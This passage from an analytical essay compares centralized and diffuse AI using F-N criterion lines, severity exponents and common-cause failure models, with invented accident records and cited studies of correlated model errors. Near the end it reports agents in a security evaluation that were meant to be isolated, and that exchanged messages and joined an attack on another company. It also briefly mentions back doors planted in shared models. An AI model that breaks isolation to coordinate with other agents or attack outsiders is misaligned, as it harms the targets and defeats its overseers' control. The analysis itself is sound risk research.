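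This would stop the owner of the four tanks from gaining by dividing the plant, because each half would get half the original limit. But it would not stop the two airlines, which exploit differences between accident sizes. It would also, awkwardly, give a plant a more lenient limit if it stores more chlorine. Jongejan admits that the method is hardly scientific and says he mainly wants to stimulate debate.

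### Expected disutility as a decision rule

Evans and Verlander propose replacing criterion lines with expected disutility, which accounts for every accident instead of only the worst point on a curve. A regulator can use it as a limit, by rejecting sites whose total is too high, or to compare options with the same cost and benefits.

The rule removes the anomaly between A and B because every part of a curve affects the result. If B's operator limited every accident to one death, B's score would fall sharply. The rule also passes the consistency test, because two systems that each exceed their limits must together exceed the sum of those limits. The airlines could still swap flights, but their combined score would stay the same, so if both failed before the swap, at least one would still fail after it.

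But expected disutility doesn't stop owners from passing by splitting a plant. With a severity exponent of 2, the four tanks have a total score of 0.0016, so the plant fails if the limit for each plant is 0.001. If the owner splits it between two companies, each scores 0.0008 and passes, just as under the Dutch line. Any fixed limit on each plant has this weakness. A regulator can avoid it by comparing national totals, which don't change when tanks change owners.

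Regulators also cannot simply minimize harm, because they could do that by closing every plant. They have to compare the reduction in harm with its cost, which requires a money value for each unit of the score. A large severity exponent then has extreme consequences. Høj values a death at 7 million Swiss francs. With Ferreira and Slesin's exponent of 3, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as about 7,000 trillion francs more harm than 1,000 separate deaths. He points out that the yearly output of all the world's countries is less than 100 trillion. Much like Keeney, he recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents instead of using a steep slope to represent them.

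### Rare accidents and uncertain frequencies

Calculating expected disutility requires a frequency for every size of accident, including sizes nobody has seen. Rheinberger and Treich describe a shortcut from Evans and Verlander's paper, which uses the share of accidents of a given size as the probability that an accident will be that size. They report the risk analyst Tim Bedford's objection that this approximation is wrong for rare events, and so is hard to defend for something like a climate catastrophe.

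The shortcut can give unstable results. Suppose an industry has had 200 fatal accidents, each with 10 deaths. With a severity exponent of 2, the average harm score is 100 per accident, and the estimated chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths is zero. If the next accident kills 1,000 people, the average rises about 50 times, to about 5,000, even though the industry may be no more dangerous than it was the day before.

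Engineers can avoid estimates of zero by working out how a plant's equipment might fail. The resulting frequencies may still be very uncertain, and a high exponent makes the uncertainty matter more. Suppose a plant has an accident that kills 10 people once in 1,000 years on average. It could also have one that kills 1,000, at a frequency analysts can only place between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000 a year. Expected deaths are then between 0.011 and 0.11 a year, a tenfold range. With an exponent of 2, expected disutility is between 1.1 and 100.1, about a 90-fold range. Using a criterion line doesn't avoid the problem, because the plant's position at 1,000 deaths is uncertain by a factor of 100.

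Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, criticizes the standard score for ignoring uncertainty about how often accidents happen. For example, two plant designs could each have an explosion that kills 1,000 people. Experts agree that the explosion has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year in the older design, but they disagree about the newer one. Half think its frequency is 1 in 5,000, and half think the explosion is impossible. The average is 1 in 10,000 for both designs, so they have the same expected disutility whatever the exponent.

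If a country built 10,000 plants of the older design, it could expect about one explosion a year. With the newer design, it would have an even chance of either no explosions or about two a year. A cautious regulator might prefer the older design, but couldn't express that preference by changing the severity exponent.

Bedford therefore says that the standard score reflects disaster aversion but risk neutrality. Disaster aversion gives extra weight to large accidents, and risk aversion, in his sense, is a dislike of uncertainty about the amount of harm. He argues that other researchers had confused the two. His alternative has a separate parameter for each, so a regulator could count every death equally and still penalize the newer design.

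The change probably makes little difference for a single plant whose accident frequencies are well understood. Jongejan describes Bedford's earlier model, from 2005, which separately scores the number of accidents of each size in a year. If accidents are so rare that two of the same size almost never happen in one year, that model can reduce to the standard sum of frequencies multiplied by N^b. The second parameter matters more when a regulator oversees many plants with the same uncertain flaw. It also requires a second value judgment, and the experiments on ambiguity aversion suggest that the public may not share a regulator's dislike of uncertainty.

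### Criterion lines as screening tools

A rule that is sometimes inconsistent can still be useful if it takes less time and money than a full cost-benefit analysis. Analysts may also find it very hard to put a value on the disruption from a major accident, which such an analysis requires. Jongejan accepts that nobody has found a sound link between criterion lines and expected utility theory, but he still thinks the lines can be a practical way to strike a rough balance between safety and other interests.

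Rheinberger and Treich describe how regulators combine the two methods. Regulators first discard the policies that would not bring the risk within the limit, then carry out a cost-benefit analysis of those that remain. Rheinberger and Treich complain that such limits have little theoretical foundation and doubt that regulators can rely on them for good decisions.

If A and B were competing designs, the regulator would discard A before anyone compared its expected deaths with B's. The later cost-benefit analysis couldn't correct the mistake, because A would no longer be an option. A line is safer as a screening tool if designs that exceed it get a closer look instead of automatic rejection. The Dutch practice of letting authorities justify an exceedance comes close to this.

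Wrongly passing B is a smaller problem where regulators draw two lines. B is only just below the upper line, so its operator would still have to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. The measure that limits every accident to one death would leave *v* unchanged, but it would prevent about 0.058 deaths a year. At the $7 million per death prevented that Spouge and Skjong use for shipping, that is worth about $400,000 a year. The operator would have to install the measure unless it cost grossly more than that.

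Engineers at the 2023 workshop in Trondheim, Norway, where Høj gave his talk, were mostly critical of F-N criteria. According to *Results of the different group discussions*, one group agreed that F-N curves are not an appropriate way to represent risk aversion, although it accepted that a large accident can harm society more than several small ones. Another group listed F-N criteria among the things to avoid, and a third listed only the misuse of F-N curves.

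In *Introduction to Risk Acceptance Criteria*, the workshop's opening talk, Köhler and Høj leave a limited role for fixed limits. They want decisions to depend mainly on whether a safety measure saves enough lives for its cost. But an extremely dangerous activity could pass this test if every measure that would make it safer is too expensive. An upper limit then serves as a "reality check" on whether the activity should go ahead at all. They add that such limits are hard to apply strictly, because risk estimates depend on what the analyst knows.

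A separate limit for each accident size can also make sense when accidents above a certain size would overwhelm local hospitals. The regulator might want to cap how often that happens, and not accept fewer small fires as compensation for exceeding the cap. Unlike expected disutility, a criterion line rules out that trade-off. But the cap would have to cover the whole region, since the hospitals would be just as full whichever plant the patients came from.

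## Comparing centralized and diffuse AI under each criterion

The argument that scale aversion favors diffuse AI has four premises. Two of them include a number, R, that anyone making the argument has to supply.

1. Centralized AI fails rarely but in very large accidents, while diffuse AI fails more often and its accidents stay small. (Fact)
2. Diffuse AI causes at most R times as many expected deaths as centralized AI. (Fact)
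3. A death in a very large accident is at least R times as bad as a death in a small one. (Value)
4. Harm from accidents should decide which arrangement to adopt. (Value)

An arrangement's yearly harm is its expected deaths multiplied by the average harm per death. If R is 10, diffuse AI can kill up to ten times as many people as centralized AI without doing more total harm, because each death is on average at most a tenth as bad. Showing that large accidents are worse is therefore not enough to favor diffuse AI, because the comparison also depends on how much worse they are and how many extra deaths diffuse AI would cause.

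Comparing harm scores makes sense for options with the same costs and benefits, but centralized and diffuse AI probably differ in both. Forethought expects that a single Western project would give the rest of the world less access to advanced AI, because it would face no competition for customers. Forethought's tentative case against centralization is mainly about the risks of concentrated power, including a coup. A coup appears on an F-N curve only if people die in it, so someone who is neutral about accident size could still prefer diffuse AI.

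### Single points of failure

Many advocates of diffuse AI rely on the claim that its accidents would be smaller. In *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, a paper from the MIT Media Lab, Singh, Lu and colleagues argue that spreading control across many entities reduces the risk of catastrophic failures from "a single compromised component". They concede that malicious participants are harder to deal with when no central authority oversees the system. Such a participant might, for example, plant a hidden back door in a shared model. They propose that a network of well-resourced "super-nodes" enforce the rules, and they think the system would stay decentralized. But whoever ran the super-nodes would hold some of the central control that the design is meant to remove.

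*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives a similar warning. If a government uses one AI agent model in every department, a flaw in that model affects them all, though the choice may seem prudent because one model is easier to test and control. Many independent organizations could also share a weakness by choosing the same model, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts this will happen if present trends continue.

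Centralization could also make some large accidents less likely. Forethought points out that a single project would have fewer security systems for thieves to break into and more money to spend on each. But it would be a more attractive target, and if it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it might have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought doesn't know which effect is stronger.

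The argument about single points of failure, even if sound, applies only to the largest accidents. Diffuse AI might still cause more deaths than centralized AI in ordinary accidents if small operators had less money and expertise for safety.

### Two invented accident records

Nobody seems to have published an F-N comparison of centralized and diffuse AI, so the one below is an illustration, and all its inputs are invented. Koessler and colleagues show an F-N diagram as one way to draw a risk limit for AI, but they don't use it for this comparison. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) describes such diagrams as a special case of the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and severity, and considers the matrix more comprehensive.

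Suppose diffuse AI causes 100 accidents a year, each killing 10 people. Suppose also that centralized AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 100,000 people, and that it causes no other accidents. Expected deaths are 1,000 a year for diffuse AI and 100 for centralized AI.

The table gives the expected disutility of each arrangement for severity exponents that came up earlier.

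| Severity exponent | Where it comes from | Diffuse AI | Centralized AI | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | Rheinberger's road safety experiment | 692 | 16 | Centralized, 44 times |
| 1 | Equal weight for every death | 1,000 | 100 | Centralized, 10 times |
| 1.07 | British rail survey, large train collisions | 1,175 | 224 | Centralized, 5 times |
| 1.2 | Griesmeyer and Okrent | 1,585 | 1,000 | Centralized, 1.6 times |
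| 2 | Wilson; slope of the Dutch line | 10,000 | 10 million | Diffuse, 1,000 times |
| 3 | Ferreira and Slesin | 100,000 | 1 trillion | Diffuse, 10 million times |

Someone can be scale averse and still prefer centralized AI. With an exponent of 1.2, an accident that kills 100,000 people counts as a million separate deaths, but diffuse AI's much higher death toll still outweighs it. Centralized AI also does better under the exponents from the two surveys, although neither survey covered accidents with close to 100,000 deaths.

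Some proposals for AI rules imply a position on this question without discussing accident size. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers eventually state the risk they will tolerate as probability times severity. If they measure severity in deaths, the result is expected deaths, which is equivalent to using an exponent of 1. A regulator who compared the two records by expected deaths would favor centralized AI by a factor of ten.

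### The break-even exponent

The verdict changes somewhere between 1.2 and 2. To find the exact point, let diffuse AI cause E₁ expected deaths a year in accidents that kill n₁ people each, and let centralized AI cause E₂ in accidents that kill n₂ each. Accidents happen E/n times a year and each scores n^b, so expected disutility is E × n^(b − 1). The two arrangements are equally bad when

E₁ × n₁^(b − 1) = E₂ × n₂^(b − 1)

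Moving the deaths to one side and the sizes to the other gives

(n₂/n₁)^(b − 1) = E₁/E₂

and taking logarithms gives the break-even exponent:

b = 1 + ln(E₁/E₂) / ln(n₂/n₁)

In the example, diffuse AI has ten times the expected deaths, and the centralized accident is 10,000 times larger than each diffuse one. The break-even exponent is 1 + ln(10)/ln(10,000), or 1.25. Diffuse AI is preferable at higher exponents, and centralized AI at lower ones.

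People who don't want to use exponents can also use the middle equation. Its left side is how much worse a death is in the large accident than in a small one, and its right side is the ratio of expected deaths. A supporter of diffuse AI therefore has to believe that each death in the 100,000-death accident is more than ten times as bad as each death in a 10-death accident.

Indirect harm might justify treating each death in a large accident as ten times as bad. At the Environmental Protection Agency's $8 million per death, 100,000 deaths cost $800 billion. If small accidents do no indirect harm, the large one would need to do another $7.2 trillion of damage, a little under a quarter of America's yearly economic output. An AI failure that killed 100,000 people could conceivably do that much damage if it also stopped payments, power or hospitals across a large country for months. An exponent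 of 2 would require about $8,000 trillion, many times the world's yearly output. The case for diffuse AI doesn't need anything like the Dutch slope, but it does need evidence about how much damage an AI catastrophe would do beyond the deaths. A catastrophe that left the economy intact would not do enough.

### Two borrowed limits

Any criterion line for AI has to come from another industry. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has publicly decided what failure rates it would accept from high-risk AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds have no frequency or death toll attached, so they can't be plotted on an F-N graph.

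Here are the results for the neutral line F = 0.01/N and the Dutch line F = 0.001/N².

| Limit | Diffuse AI: allowed frequency of 10 or more deaths | Diffuse AI: excess | Centralized AI: allowed frequency of 100,000 or more deaths | Centralized AI: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01/N | 1 in 1,000 a year | 100,000 times | 1 in 10 million a year | 10,000 times |
| 0.001/N² | 1 in 100,000 a year | 10 million times | 1 in 10 trillion a year | 10 billion times |

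Both arrangements fail both tests, so a pass-or-fail result can't help a regulator choose between them. A regulator who follows the minimax rule picks the arrangement with the smaller excess, which is centralized AI under the neutral line and diffuse AI under the Dutch line. These rankings match those from the harm scores with exponents of 1 and 2, respectively, because each record contains only one size of accident.

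The failures mean little, because both limits suit a single site. The neutral line allows a source with one kind of accident to cause up to 0.01 expected deaths a year, while TU Delft puts deaths on Dutch roads at about 650 a year. A country that tolerates that many road deaths is unlikely to limit all of its AI to 0.01 deaths a year. The Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* warns that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

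Choosing an anchor for AI as a whole would make the test more informative, but the choice would determine the result. Centralized AI would pass and diffuse AI would fail under a limit of 300/N, while the reverse would be true under a limit of 100,000/N².

The Dutch flood committee's criterion, expected deaths plus three standard deviations, partly avoids this borrowing because it applies to a national total. If the 100 small accidents happen independently, diffuse AI's yearly toll has a standard deviation of 100 deaths, which gives a criterion total of 1,300. Centralized AI has a standard deviation of about 3,160 and a total of nearly 9,600. Diffuse AI's total is therefore about seven times lower, a much smaller difference than the factor of 1,000 from squaring deaths. With the policy factor that reproduces the Dutch industrial limit, the permitted total is 3, so both arrangements fail this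 criterion too.

Limits on individual risk give a different result. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) brings the distinction between individual and societal risk into the debate over AI thresholds. If 100 million people share the risk equally, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying under diffuse AI and a 1 in 1 million chance under centralized AI. The Health and Safety Executive treats 1 in 10,000 as the most that a member of the public should bear, and 1 in 1 million as the edge of what is broadly acceptable. Both arrangements are well below the maximum, even though centralized AI could kill 100,000 people at once. Centralized AI would exceed the agency's separate guideline for societal risk by a factor of five. That guideline covers only accidents with 50 or more deaths, so it would not apply to any of the diffuse accidents.

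### A million operators

So far, each arrangement has counted as one source of risk. Now suppose a million independent operators share responsibility for diffuse AI's accidents equally, so each causes one 10-death accident every 10,000 years on average. The neutral line allows one such accident every 1,000 years. Every operator therefore passes, at a tenth of the allowed rate, while the country still has 100 accidents and 1,000 deaths a year.

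If each of the million operators used its full allowance at 10 deaths, there would be 1,000 such accidents and 10,000 deaths a year. A regulator who sets the limit for each operator has therefore accepted that toll in advance, perhaps without calculating it. Evans and Verlander's principle is that a combined system's limit should be the sum of its parts' limits, so the million operators together would also pass. They would fail only if the regulator set a limit for the total.

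The Dutch line has the same problem, but only at larger numbers of operators. Each of the million operators exceeds the limit tenfold, but with ten million operators each would be exactly at the limit, and with a billion each would be a hundred times below it. Such numbers are plausible if every user of a personal AI agent counts as an operator. Singh and colleagues expect that giving a whole population personal agents would mean coordinating billions of them.

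A centralized developer could likewise ask the regulator to assess each of its million customers separately. Each customer would then account for a one in a billion chance of the large accident, which also passes the neutral line. Most people would reject this, because all the customers would share one accident with one cause. But a regulator who assesses diffuse AI per operator and centralized AI as a whole favors diffuse AI by a factor of a million before looking at any accidents.

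### Who should answer for the total

Existing safety rules don't settle what counts as one source. The Health and Safety Executive's limit applies to "a single major industrial activity", and its examples include all the chemical units that one company controls on a site, a cross-country pipeline, and a railway line that carries dangerous goods. The limit would apply to each AI operator separately if operators are treated like chemical sites, but to all uses of a model combined if a widely used model is treated like a railway line.

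The practice varies even for pipelines. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Societal Risk Criteria And Pipelines* (2012) reports that the British Standards Institution applied the government's criteria to each kilometer of pipeline, because a kilometer was thought to pose about as much risk to the public as a typical medium-sized chemical site. British gas engineers instead plotted the existing network's record per mile and drew their "broadly acceptable" line just above it, reasoning that society already tolerated the network. Doing the same for AI would approve whatever accident rate the industry had at the time.

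One solution is to divide a national limit among the operators, as Jongejan suggested for plants. With a million operators, TU Delft's formula lowers the anchor from the Dutch 0.001 to 0.000001. Each operator could then have a 10-death accident only once in 100 million years, and the operators in the example exceed that limit 10,000-fold. This protects the public, but a small clinic could never demonstrate such a low frequency. Each share would also shrink whenever new operators entered the market, so a clinic could exceed its limit without changing anything.

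Koessler and colleagues give a more manageable example from American rocket launches. Regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which barely changed the total risk allowed. Koessler and colleagues' general rule is that a limit should be stricter if it covers a smaller part of the total. This is easy to follow when one company controls all three hazards at a launch site, but much harder with a million operators who don't know each other.

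Model developers could be held responsible for more of the total harm, since one developer may supply thousands of operators and can fix a flaw for all of them. But Koessler and colleagues think risk limits on developers are especially warranted where a single event does large-scale harm and nobody further down the supply chain could be held accountable. The centralized accident fits that description, but the 100 small ones mostly don't, because each has a local operator who could be held accountable. Developers of open-weight models would also be held responsible for users they can't control.

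Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers now take another approach and assess marginal risk, the amount that a new system adds to some baseline. This would hide the total risk entirely. In the example, one more operator adds 0.001 expected deaths to a baseline of 1,000, which looks negligible, and so does the next operator's addition. The European transport rule that a new system must be no riskier than the best existing ones would also admit every new operator. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines could let the overall risk rise unnoticed, and they list tracking accumulated risk as an unsolved problem. Koessler and colleagues see a further danger if companies count the expected risk from their competitors as part of the baseline, because each company might then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

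The regulator has the best claim to set the limit on total risk, because no operator can control how many others there are. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI, but it asks each developer to set its own tolerance until regulators step in. Developers have made little progress on this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 0% for how it set its tolerance, having found no sign that the company had consulted the public or compared its approach with other industries' norms.

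A public authority would still have to account for total risk, which can grow with the number of operators even if each stays within its limit. In American aviation, the regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* converts to one in 114,155 years for a single plane flying continuously. With 114,155 planes flying continuously, the same rule would permit about one such failure a year, and with twice as many planes it would permit about two. To hold AI's total risk steady, a regulator would have to tighten the limit on each operator as the industry grew, or cap the number of operators in the most dangerous uses, though a cap would make AI less diffuse.

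### Which inputs matter most

The table changes the invented numbers one at a time, except where it keeps expected deaths fixed.

| Change | Expected deaths, diffuse AI | Expected deaths, centralized AI | Break-even exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 1.25 |
| Large accident ten times likelier, 1 in 100 a year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Large accident ten times rarer, 1 in 10,000 a year | 1,000 | 10 | 1.5 |
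| Large accident kills 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Large accident kills 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.67 |
| Ten times as many small accidents | 10,000 | 100 | 1.5 |
| Small accidents kill 1 each, same expected deaths | 1,000 | 100 | 1.2 |
| Small accidents kill 100 each, same expected deaths | 1,000 | 100 | 1.33 |

The break-even point barely changes with how diffuse AI's deaths are grouped, and depends much more on the ratio of expected deaths between the two arrangements. If expected deaths are equal, any exponent above 1 favors diffuse AI. If centralized AI causes more expected deaths, even an exponent of 1, which weighs every death equally, favors diffuse AI.

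The comparison depends heavily on the chance of the large accident, which is very hard to estimate. With an exponent of 1, diffuse AI is better only if that chance is above 1 in 100 a year. The threshold falls to about 1 in 630 with an exponent of 1.2 and to 1 in a million with an exponent of 2. Someone who squares deaths needs only a rough estimate, because few people would claim that the chance for a centralized AI system is below 1 in a million a year. For someone with an exponent near 1, the choice depends on a probability that experts can't measure.

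Expert surveys do not settle the comparison between centralized and diffuse AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put the probability of a catastrophic outcome from power centralization by 2030 at 11%, or roughly 3% a year, even with practical safety measures. If such an outcome killed 100,000 people, centralized AI would cause about 3,000 expected deaths a year, and diffuse AI would be preferable at any exponent above about 0.9. But the same experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome from weapons and cyberattacks at 12%, and wide access to capable AI could make that outcome more likely. They did not estimate either risk separately for centralized and diffuse AI.

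This result also depends on the assumption that diffuse AI never has a large accident. Suppose it has a 1 in a million chance per year of killing 100,000 people at once, perhaps through a flaw that many operators share. Its expected deaths rise only from 1,000 to 1,000.1, but with an exponent of 2 its harm score doubles. If the chance is instead 1 in 10,000 per year, the score is about 100 times the original, and diffuse AI's advantage over centralized AI falls from a factor of 1,000 to about 10.

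## When many AI systems fail together

The invented record of diffuse AI looked good at high severity exponents because its accidents stayed small, but they stay small only if the systems fail independently. Nuclear engineers have the same worry about backup equipment. A reactor may have two cooling pumps so that one can take over if the other fails, but one flood could disable both. This is a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail at once because of something they share.

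### The beta-factor model

The engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple model of such failures in 1975. It splits each component's probability of failure into two parts. One part comes from causes that affect only that component, and the other from causes that disable every component in the group at once. The beta factor is the shared part as a fraction of the total. (It has nothing to do with the Dutch policy factor β.)

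Suppose each of two pumps has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause that disables both (a beta factor of 0.1). The shared cause then disables both pumps with a probability of 0.001, and coinciding separate failures add only 0.00008, so total failure is about 11 times as likely as with independent pumps. A third pump would make total failure 100 times less likely if all three were independent, but with a cause that disables every pump, the chance stays at about 1 in 1,000 no matter how many are added.

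Real causes often disable only some components, so American analysts now mostly use more detailed models. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that gives a separate probability to each number of simultaneous failures. Analysts estimate these probabilities by counting how many recorded failure events disabled one component, how many disabled two, and so on. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, about 1.1% of events disable two at once, so in a pair of pumps about 2% of each pump's failures are shared. When the cause is environmental, such as debris or smoke, 3.5% of events disable two pumps at once.

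Common-cause failures at American nuclear plants have become much less frequent. Ma and colleagues count 164 recorded events from 1997 to 2001 and 13 from 2017 to 2020. This suggests that industries can reduce shared failures, which could encourage defenders of diffuse AI. But the estimates rest on decades of records about similar equipment. Ma and colleagues also say that when one digital system can disable many others, analysts should map those dependencies explicitly instead of relying on the factors they use for hardware. An AI model that a thousand hospitals use is a dependency of this kind.

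### A thousand systems and one shared cause

Suppose 1,000 organizations each run an AI system that has a 1 in 100 chance per year of a failure that kills one person. If the systems fail independently, the mean toll is 10 deaths a year, and the average of the squared yearly toll (the mean square) is about 110. The chance of more than 30 deaths in a year is below 1 in 10 million.

Suppose a tenth of each system's failure probability comes from a cause that makes all of them fail. Each year, 1,000 people then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying together. The mean stays near 10, but the mean square rises to about 1,090. The table covers other beta factors.

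| Beta factor | Yearly chance that all 1,000 fail together | Mean deaths per year | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Practically none | 10 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 208 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,090 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 200 | 10 | 5,030 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 10,000 |

Someone who weighs every death equally has no reason to prefer one row to another, but for someone who squares the yearly death toll, even a beta factor of 0.01 is almost twice as bad as independent failures. The Dutch flood committee's criterion, the mean plus three standard deviations, rises from about 19 with independent failures to about 104 with a beta factor of 0.1.

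These figures are based on the year's total death toll. A regulator who scores each accident separately has to decide whether a shared failure is one accident or 1,000. With an exponent of 2 and a beta factor of 0.1, expected disutility is about 1,009 if the shared failure counts as one accident. If each death counts as a separate accident because it happened in a different building, expected disutility is 10, the same as with independent systems.

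Grouping deaths by cause seems the better default for AI, since otherwise the worst outcome would be recorded as many small accidents. But the right grouping depends on why large accidents are given extra weight. If the reason is that they fill up local hospitals, 1,000 deaths with a common cause but scattered across a country may do no more indirect harm than 1,000 unrelated ones. The common cause matters more than the location if the concern is damage to public trust or to a national payment system.

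### How rare shared failures have to be

Suppose the diffuse AI in the invented example could also have a shared failure that kills 100,000 people, as many as the centralized accident. The centralized accident has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, and the next table varies the chance of the shared failure.

| Yearly chance of the shared failure | Expected deaths, diffuse AI | Diffuse AI's advantage at an exponent of 2 | Break-even exponent |
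|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 times | 1.25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,010 | 9.9 times | 1.26 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1,050 | 2 times | 1.33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,100 | None | None |

A shared failure that accounts for only 1% of diffuse AI's expected deaths removes about 99% of its advantage. It barely changes the break-even exponent, so almost everyone who preferred diffuse AI before would still prefer it, but much less strongly. A moderate loss of benefits or a moderate increase in regulation could now outweigh that preference.

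Stronger scale aversion can't restore diffuse AI's advantage. Both arrangements can now have an accident of the same size. That accident is ten times rarer under diffuse AI, so the advantage stays below a factor of ten at any exponent. Without the shared failure, the advantage was a factor of 10 million at an exponent of 3. The argument for diffuse AI therefore needs evidence that its operators are much less likely to fail together than a centralized system is to fail.

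### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Operators who all use one model share its flaws, but it is less clear how much they gain by using different models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The real pairs agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. On a second set of 12,032 questions with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

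Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

They also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview at all. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably weak, and any competent screener would reject them, so shared error can't explain the whole difference.

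The same doubt applies to the test questions, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) points out. Two students who have never met will both tend to fail the hardest questions in an exam. When Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the two sets of questions with a statistical model that accounts for difficulty, most of the excess correlation between language models shrank sharply, and some of it turned slightly negative.

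Jo and colleagues conclude that their data cannot show whether the models are independent or so alike that the method misses the similarity. In their second experiment, they found almost no excess correlation when they analyzed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training. The correlation emerged only as they added models from other developers. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the method treats the affected questions as hard. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible allowance for difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

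The death toll doesn't depend on why systems fail together. If a new kind of cyberattack defeats every hospital's AI system, patients are in the same danger whether it succeeds because the systems learned from the same data or because it would have defeated any system. The reason matters when choosing a remedy, because using different models helps only if the shared data was the problem.

Test scores may also overstate how often systems would fail at the same time. In a test, every model gets the same question, but a hundred hospitals see different patients on different days. Shared weaknesses cause simultaneous failures only when something affects all the systems at once, such as a cyberattack, a market crash or a faulty update.

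### When every model fails

How often pairs of models fail together is also an unreliable guide to how often larger groups do. Suppose three systems each fail half the time, and any two of them both fail a quarter of the time, as they would if they were independent. All three might still fail together an eighth of the time, a quarter of the time (if the number of systems failing is always odd) or never (if it is always even). Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore measured directly how often all the models fail on the same question.

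Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers competition mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on the same 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%) that all of them attempted. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.1%. The observed and predicted rates matched for groups of two models, but the gap widened as Chen added more. Chen's explanation, which closely resembles the beta-factor model, is that a few problems are too hard for all the models and the models err independently on the rest.

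We can get a rough beta factor from these results. The best model got 16.4% of the problems wrong, so about a third of its errors were on problems that all 67 models got wrong. For 63 programming problems and 18 models, the share was about 45%. For 130 multiple-choice science questions it was zero, because there was no question that every model got wrong. But when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the science questions, there were 10 that no model could answer. When many models guess among a few options, at least one model is likely to be right by luck, so the multiple-choice format may have hidden failures they all shared.

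These shares are far higher than the 2% for nuclear pumps, but they are unsuitable for a risk assessment. Chen's paper is a preprint by one author at a company, and the counts of 17, 10 and 5 are small. An error in the answer key would also look like a failure of every model. Test writers choose hard problems, while deployed systems mostly do routine work.

Other measurements suggest that how independently AI models fail depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Across the 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), most of the leading models drifted in very similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. A hospital network that chose Claude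 and Gemini as independent backups because of the second result might still have both fail together on another task.

### Shared suppliers and agents that coordinate

Organizations can fail together even when their models have nothing in common. In July 2024, a faulty update to security software from CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of those running Windows. The crashes did so much damage because many of the computers belonged to organizations that provide essential services.

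In October 2025, an Amazon database service became unreachable in one American region, and many unrelated websites and apps stopped working. Amazon traced the outage to automated processes that interfered with each other and left the service's address record empty. A similar outage could stop rival AI models that run on the same cloud.

An outage is a milder failure than a harmful action because it may do little damage if people can take over the system's work. A hospital that can still schedule operations by hand loses some time, but one that has dismissed its schedulers may have to cancel operations. The beta factor may therefore be high for outages and low for deaths, but the one for deaths could rise as organizations lose the ability to work without AI.

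A shared flaw can also remain after the model that caused it is no longer used. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) warns that programmers who rely on the same AI tools will receive similar code, which could create similar vulnerabilities at several large technology companies. Even if those companies later switched to different tools, their existing code could leave them all open to the same attack.

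The systems in these examples all fail passively, but AI agents can also spread a failure by communicating. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported on an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out against another company during a security evaluation in July. The roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The case shows that copies meant to run separately can still act together. It does not show that agents from rival organizations would cooperate in this way, because these agents all came from one developer.

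Rival developers can also share safety contractors. Test incidents at Meta and Google in 2026 involved the same contractor, Irregular. That alone doesn't establish that Irregular caused either incident, but when two companies use the same contractor for testing, a weakness in its procedures could affect both.

### What independence costs

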